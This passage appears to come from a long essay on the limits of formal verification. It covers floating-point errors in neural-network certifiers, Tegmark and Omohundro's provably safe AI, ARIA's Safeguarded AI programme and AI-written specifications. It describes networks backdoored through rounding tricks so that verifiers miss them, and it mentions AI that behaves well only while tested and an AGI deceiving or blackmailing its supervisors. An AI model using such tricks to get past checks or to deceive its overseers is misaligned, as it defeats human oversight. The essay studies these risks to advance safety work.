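The small example above used real numbers, and so do most verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Consider

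f(x) = (x + 16777216) − 16777216

Over the real numbers, f(x) is x, so f(1) = 1. But 16,777,216 is 2²⁴, and the 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so the next number it can store is 16,777,218. The sum 16,777,217 falls halfway between them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0. If x is even slightly larger than 1, the sum rounds up and f gives 2. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic can correctly prove that f(x) lies between 0.9 and 1.1 whenever x does, yet a 32-bit machine will return either 0 or 2 for every such x.

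This is Fetzer's gap, even though the chip follows its manual exactly, because the proof relies on an axiom that is false for the chip's arithmetic. One of Hoare's nine axioms of arithmetic, for example, states that the grouping of additions does not matter. It matters here, because subtracting 16,777,216 from itself first and then adding x gives the right answer.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that real networks have the same problem. They trained two networks, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs. For each network, they took 32 images that had been certified as robust using a verifier called MIPVerify. They darkened each image until it only just passed MIPVerify's check, used the verifier to find the nearby image with the smallest margin, and made tiny random changes to that image. They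 repeated this for five standard ways of running the network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image within the permitted distance that the network labelled differently, although MIPVerify's result had ruled this out. Of these 82 cases, 32 came from a fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard rejected the idea of allowing a safety margin, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because someone who designs the network can make the rounding errors as large as they like. Szász and colleagues did so in 2025 by hiding a calculation like f inside a digit classifier, so that its result would switch the network between normal and malicious behaviour. The network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested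 detected this. The makers of some verifiers had made sure that rounding in the verifier could not invalidate a proof about the real-number network, but people run the network in floating-point arithmetic.

The order of additions can also matter, and a graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many images it processes together. On such a chip, another of their altered networks was 0.11% accurate when it received one image at a time and 98.11% accurate with ten. Every verifier caught that one, but several missed a similar network whose malicious behaviour also appeared in one of the tested set-ups.

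### Repairs and what they assume

Murray started from a certifier that had a machine-checked proof and calculated in exact fractions. The certifier used a Lipschitz constant, which usually overstates a network's sensitivity, so he asked whether the overestimate was large enough to cover rounding errors. For three ordinary networks it nearly was. He found false certificates only for distances of about two millionths or less, and none for unaltered test images at the distances people normally use. Bevier and his colleagues had argued in 1989 that the gap between circuits and mathematics was too small to matter, which seems right for honestly trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

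It is wrong for networks built to mislead the certifier. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it out in the next layer, much as f does. The network's accuracy hardly changed. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but a search refuted 24 of those certificates. The same method produced at least 370 false certificates for a network trained on colour photographs.

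His repair adds a term to the check. If L is the Lipschitz constant, the old certifier required m > L·ε, and the new one requires

m > L·ε + E

where E is a proved limit on the effect of rounding, for the given image and for every image within ε of it. In the small example, 0.3 > 0.2 + E holds as long as E is below 0.1, and rounding in such a small calculation is far below that. A network that contained f would have an E of about 1 and would fail.

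The new check rejected every false certificate he had found. For the ordinary digit classifier, it lowered the share of test images certified from 95.74% to 95.50%. For the colour photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but rose to 32.95% when the network was also run in higher precision to measure the actual errors. The check certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

Another approach is to translate the network into a C program and give it to a general program verifier that supports floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such verifiers on 912 problems. The verifier with the most correct answers got 375 right and 69 wrong in its best configuration. The best result without any wrong answers was 162 correct.

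Murray acknowledges that his proof assumes the machine rounds every operation separately in the standard way, whereas many chips fuse several operations or use special routines. He also acknowledges that, although he checked the theory with Rocq, the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Even if someone modeled the fused operations and verified the Python, the guarantee would still depend on the compiler and the circuits working correctly.

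The competition's organisers met the same difficulty when they had to decide whether a counterexample was valid. They used to allow a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 they began running each proposed counterexample on a specified version of a particular program and requiring an exact violation before it could overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes borderline results repeatable but still dependent on the software.

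### A distance between pixels in place of a pedestrian

Even a perfect account of rounding would not answer Smith's objection. To prove that a car's vision network recognises every pedestrian, engineers would need a specification that separates pixel arrays that show a pedestrian from those that do not, and nobody knows how to write one. People train networks for such tasks largely because they cannot state the rule. Researchers instead start with a photograph that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image within ε of it.

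This specification does not require the label to be right. In Murray's results for colour photographs, before he allowed for rounding, the certifier approved 46.12% of the test images, but only 35.95% were both certified and correctly labelled. For about one image in ten, the certificate therefore guaranteed that the network would keep giving the same wrong answer.

The distance is also a poor measure of what people mean by similar pictures. One of the competition's sets allows each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range, a single step of brightness. When a pedestrian takes one pace forward, many pixels change by far more than that, so the proof does not cover the second picture. Raising ε does not solve the problem. If ε were half the brightness range, every possible image would lie within ε of a plain grey one, and a network that was robust around the grey image would have to give them all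 the same label.

Smith's example of the rising moon applies to neural networks too. One set of verification problems uses networks that sort images into 43 classes of German road sign. Such a network must assign one of these classes to any image, including a picture of the moon, and a verifier might well prove that the choice is robust. Smith thought learned models would leave out less of the world than handwritten ones. That may be true of the networks' weights, but their specifications are cruder than the ones he criticised in 1985.

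Other properties are closer to what people want, especially when the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as speeds. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 sets.

| Task of the network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | The advice meets set conditions for given flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in a set range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
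| Predict settings for a power grid | Violations of physical and safety limits stay small | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Steer a small drone | The drone's motion stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Recognise indoor objects | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognise road signs | The label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A refuted property doesn't necessarily reveal a danger on the road or in the air, because the people who set these problems sometimes choose hard or false properties on purpose. But each counterexample is a specific input that engineers can examine.

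The camera problems replace pixel distance with a movement in the world, which is an improvement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The drone in the stability proofs is a neural network trained to imitate a drone's motion. In another set, one network generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. A proof shows that the estimate agrees with the chosen distance, but only for pictures the first network generates, so it does not cover a lorry on its side if that network never learned to draw one. Smith's "relative consistency" describes this quite well.

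Researchers have tried the same approach with language. One set of problems uses small networks meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks for medical advice. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The network had to classify every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs also may not cover rewordings the researchers did not think of, because these can fall outside the box.

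## Proposals for provably safe AI and the objections to them

Researchers who verify neural networks usually prove modest properties, such as that a tiny change to a picture won't change the label the network gives it. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed using proofs to keep humans in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any task. In 2024, they and fifteen other researchers made a more cautious proposal called guaranteed safe AI. Some objections to both proposals repeat what Smith and Fetzer said in the 1980s, while others concern what anyone can feasibly model or specify.

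### Proof as a limit on what AI can do

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, start from the fact that no one, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. An AGI might deceive, bribe or blackmail its supervisors. But if it has to supply a proof with every program it writes or action it recommends, people can test the proof with a simple checker and don't have to trust the AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker only 300 lines long.

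Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the computer runs it only if the proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro want graphics chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines to enforce such rules in hardware. In one of their examples, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Provably safe equipment would stop them at several stages, because the design software, the DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating.

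Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect to prove such things about neural networks, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy". They would instead train networks to do a task, then extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automatic tool analysed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. His team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the method works for all numbers, not only those in the training data. The example demonstrates the extraction step well, but addition has an exact specification, unlike the task of recognising a pedestrian.

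"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the claim in its title on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem states that anything true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there "must be a way to violate it", which a malicious AGI may find.

The theorem does not show that a real system is unsafe whenever its safety cannot be proved. For example, a proof that two planes are never on a runway at once needs the premise that pilots wait for clearance. The other premises allow a pilot to land without clearance, but it does not follow that any real pilot will. The argument works better for a digital circuit with a complete and accurate description. The circuit has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of inputs leads to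 a failure. Fetzer and Smith raised the question of whether a description is complete and accurate.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
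- The verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

On Smith's diagram, the parts look like this:

```
AI system  <--- verifier --->  world model  <--- ? --->  world
```

The verifier checks only the left-hand link, as a proof of Hoare's division program does. The right-hand link depends on the world model, much as it depends on domain assumptions in Jackson's account. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every potential effect that matters to the specification, if possible by including too much rather than too little. Smith thought nobody could be sure that a model covered everything that mattered.

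They rank possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
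| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automatic search for failures, using the system's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The highest level for world models avoids Smith's problem by using no world model, but this limits what can be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, a proof could show that a program never prints a certain password, but not that its advice never injures anyone.

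Their case against relying on tests resembles McCarthy's and Dijkstra's. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that an AI system, unlike the ordinary programs Dijkstra dealt with, might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test is over. A malicious developer can also hide a backdoor that is extremely hard to find without knowing what triggers it.

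### Objections that Smith and Fetzer had already made

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

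Dickson first objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. This combines Fetzer's argument with Smith's, as Avra Cohn did when she wrote about Viper. Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept this objection, since they promise a guarantee only relative to a world model. They reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Ladkin answered Smith in much the same way.

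Tegmark and Omohundro were less careful. They wrote that equipment under their scheme would obey its rules because breaking them is "provably physically impossible". Fetzer's argument applies directly to that phrase. Elsewhere in the paper they list an unsolved problem that undermines it: how to bound the errors that arise from treating a physical device as a computation.

Omohundro defended provably safe AI in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists already have a complete formal understanding of the laws that govern ordinary experience, and that engineers can base their models on those laws. One reader objected that nobody has derived how water freezes from fundamental physics without relying on measurements of water. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a safety proof based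 on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised".

Goertzel's worry seems the less serious of the two. Bridges designed using Newton's laws did not become less safe when Einstein revised Newton's physics. The bigger difficulty is that physical laws alone do not describe particular things. Dalrymple and colleagues note that we could not tell from even a perfect theory of physics whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

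#### Uncertainty inside the model

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to state how uncertain they are. Suppose people have good reason to believe that a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, then the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. They therefore suggest running a system for a limited time, then verifying it again before it continues.

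The formula is correct but requires a value for ε, and the engineers at Thule had no way to estimate the chance that they had forgotten something like the moon. Once the moon rose, the error was also certain to recur, so it would have been misleading to treat it as a small risk at each step.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to model people's behaviour without probabilities. The world model lists the things a person might do, and the verifier has to prove that the system is safe whichever of them the person does. A model of collision avoidance could let each crew either obey the system or ignore it, which would cover the crew at Überlingen who followed the controller instead. But it would then be impossible to prove safe separation without further safeguards. Including more possibilities makes a model more likely to cover what happens, but it also makes safety harder to prove.

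#### Hardware under attack

Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA machine can know that it matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and checking every wire and transistor may be impossible. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the hardware at all.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to protect hardware with sensors that detect changes in conditions such as temperature, pressure and electric fields. If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its cryptographic keys and becomes useless to the intruder. They would like a proof that such a device detects every physically possible attack, but they list this as a research problem. They also point out that an attacker could disable a device by setting off its defences.

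This is Fetzer's argument again, but an adversary makes it more serious. In 1989 Bevier and his colleagues could reasonably say that physical gates follow their Boolean functions closely enough, because random errors are rare. But an attacker looks for conditions that make the gates deviate from those functions and then creates them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

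### Objections about feasibility

Someone who accepts that all guarantees are relative to a model can still doubt that anyone will build the models. Most of Dickson's essay is about this doubt.

#### Viruses and human bodies

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do requires simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated than that one.

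The simulation would also need data about a real body. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, the data for a whole brain would fill about 1.4 billion one-terabyte disks. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

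A commenter on Dickson's essay thought Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no model of the human body. This property is much easier to prove, but the proof would not cover a new virus missing from the list. The criticism of Dickson is only partly fair, because the paper also contains the ambitious version, whose world model would relate molecular structures to disease.

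#### Defining harm

A safety specification has to define harm. Suppose it forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on what the listener does with it and on many facts about the listener's life. Dalrymple and colleagues consider instead forbidding advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so even "misinformation" has no obvious formal definition.

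Measurable substitutes are risky too. If a hospital measured harm by the number of complaints, an AI system could satisfy the specification by making it harder to complain. Dalrymple and colleagues call this danger Goodhart's law and conclude that specifications for powerful systems may need to be very accurate.

They reply that many useful tasks don't require a general definition. It is much easier to specify that a robot should stay out of a certain area, or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. A whole system may also be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers cannot define what it means for a car's vision network to recognise every pedestrian, but they can require the car not to hit anyone.

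#### Harm to things outside the proof

Another reader in the LessWrong discussion gave an example that involves only software. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is far harder to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need a description of all the other software the program might affect.

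Omohundro's main aim is to protect infrastructure from attack, which avoids this problem. If engineers verify the database server, they don't have to prove that every program on the internet is harmless to it. But the approach protects only what people have verified. One reader suggested that an AGI could build its own factories underground or in space, and Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems were a "potentially huge" issue.

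#### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to monitor the world for signs that the model is wrong. In a self-driving car, a simpler backup system would take over when the monitor finds a problem, because switching off a moving car would be dangerous. The backup would satisfy a smaller set of safety rules and rely on weaker assumptions about the road.

Monitoring is the best of their answers to Smith, because it can detect a mistake that nobody anticipated. At Thule, a monitor that checked for predicted impact points could have flagged the false alarm, which had none, even if its designers had never thought of the moon. But monitoring is of little use if it detects the mistake too late, for example when the first sign is an outbreak of disease. A backup also doesn't help if it has the same fault as the main system, as Ariane 5's backup navigation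 unit did.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas with good public records is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple, set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could be useful in areas such as energy grids while a verified "gatekeeper" checked its actions. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such gatekeepers.

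In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its verification tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools.

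ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and progress had shown this to be false. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave another reason in May 2026. She wrote in the revised programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

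So ARIA's change of course did not come from accepting Dickson's objections, but it did move the programme to a subject that models fit unusually well. ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. ARIA argues that engineers can in principle describe every way such an attack could enter. The definition excludes attacks through deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA quotes an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost would fall outside the proofs.

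The call concedes, as critics said in the 1980s, that the specification may be incomplete, that the description of possible attacks may omit real ones, and that assumptions about the trusted parts of a system may fail. ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack the verified software. In each eight-week cycle, the developers would build and verify a component for six weeks, the attackers would try to break it for one week, and the developers would spend the last week learning from the results.

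This method has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme. Attackers tested vehicles running formally verified software, including a manned helicopter, and the verified components withstood the attacks. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to code used on millions of Android phones. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to judge the projects.

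The older idea remains part of the programme's theoretical work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on proofs that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. She also lists one of Dickson's objections among the open problems, writing that people need good reason to trust that a proof is about the system in question.

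Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but says it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". A verified firewall can prevent certain attacks, whether a person or an AI system launches them, but it does not help determine whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound.

### Specifications when proofs are cheap

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon help with models and specifications. AI has since written proofs of famous theorems, so the first part of that forecast has come true. Verifying the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. ARIA now cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for which AI models had to write the programs and the proofs. They succeeded in 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean.

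If a machine can write both the program and the proof, people mainly have to check the specification and the assumptions. Ammann expects trust to concentrate there. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to remain in charge of writing specifications, with AI only helping them include everything they want. But developers now ask AI to write specifications too, and these may not match what people meant.

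Shuvendu Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between an informal request and a program's precise behaviour the "intent gap". He thinks closing this gap will determine whether AI makes software more reliable "or merely more abundant". A full specification is not always necessary. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the result could be 1, 2, 3 or just 1, 3. Showing the user both results is enough to find out which one they meant.

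#### Specifications that accept wrong programs

Researchers have often judged a specification by whether a given program satisfies it, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out. This is a poor test if the program may be wrong. Consider the faulty version of Hoare's division program, which divides 10 by 5 to get quotient 1 and remainder 5. For positive x and y, an AI model might write any of these specifications:

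| Specification | Does the faulty program satisfy it? | What the specification gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y | No | Nothing |
| x = q·y + r | Yes | It is too weak to exclude the wrong remainder |
| x = q·y + r and 0 < r ≤ y | Yes | It copies the program's mistake |

The last specification would even reject the right answer, which is quotient 2 and remainder 0.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, looked for such errors using 1,403 C programs people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave AI models the contest problem and a program, without saying whether the program was right, and asked for a formal specification. Some wrong programs passed verification because the specification was too weak or repeated the program's mistake. Instructing the models to work out what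 the problem required before they saw the program did not fully solve this.

For correct programs, adding the English description of the problem did not make the specifications more likely to pass. Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, a method named after Hoare that uses a model to reason about a program's states in ordinary English. It predicted whether a program met its requirement more accurately than the formal specifications did. A verifier's approval can therefore be less reliable than an informal review if nobody has checked the specification.

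*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a more informative way to score specifications of Java programs. It separates correctness (allowing the right behaviour) from completeness (excluding the wrong behaviour). By this standard, x = q·y + r is correct but incomplete, and the specification that copies the program's mistake is neither correct nor complete.

Some models have trouble producing a usable specification. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports a test of 25 models with downloadable weights on translating English descriptions into TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport designed. With the best prompting method, only 56 of 650 attempts (8.6%) passed an automatic check. The other three methods produced no passes because of file errors. The models, some of them small, were well behind the best of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

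#### AI judges

AI models can also compare a specification with the original request. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements. In one pair, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the formal contract described removing the last. A program that removed the last element would satisfy that contract, and its proof would be valid. The programs in all 182 faulty Dafny examples passed verification in this way.

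A single model that saw the requirement and the formal statement together scored 80% to 84%, depending on the language. The score is the average of the share of good pairs it accepted and the share of bad pairs it rejected. Amster and colleagues thought reading the requirement first biased the model towards finding it in the formal text. They therefore had one model translate the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and another compare the two English texts. This raised the scores to 88% to 93%, though in a related version of the test the advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge.

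Those scores would still leave people with a lot to check. For Dafny, the two-step method caught 94.5% of the bad contracts and accepted 91.7% of the good ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 specifications, of which 10 are wrong. The method would catch nine or ten of them but also reject about 82 good ones, so roughly nine out of ten warnings would be false alarms. Amster and colleagues also created most of the bad examples by fixed rules, such as negating a statement or changing a number, and real misunderstandings may be harder to spot.

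Better models will probably improve these figures, so this part of the dispute is about feasibility. Smith's objection would remain even with a perfect judge, because the judge compares the specification only with what somebody wrote down. A formal specification could have translated the Air Force's 1957 requirement for Thule faithfully and still not have mentioned the moon.
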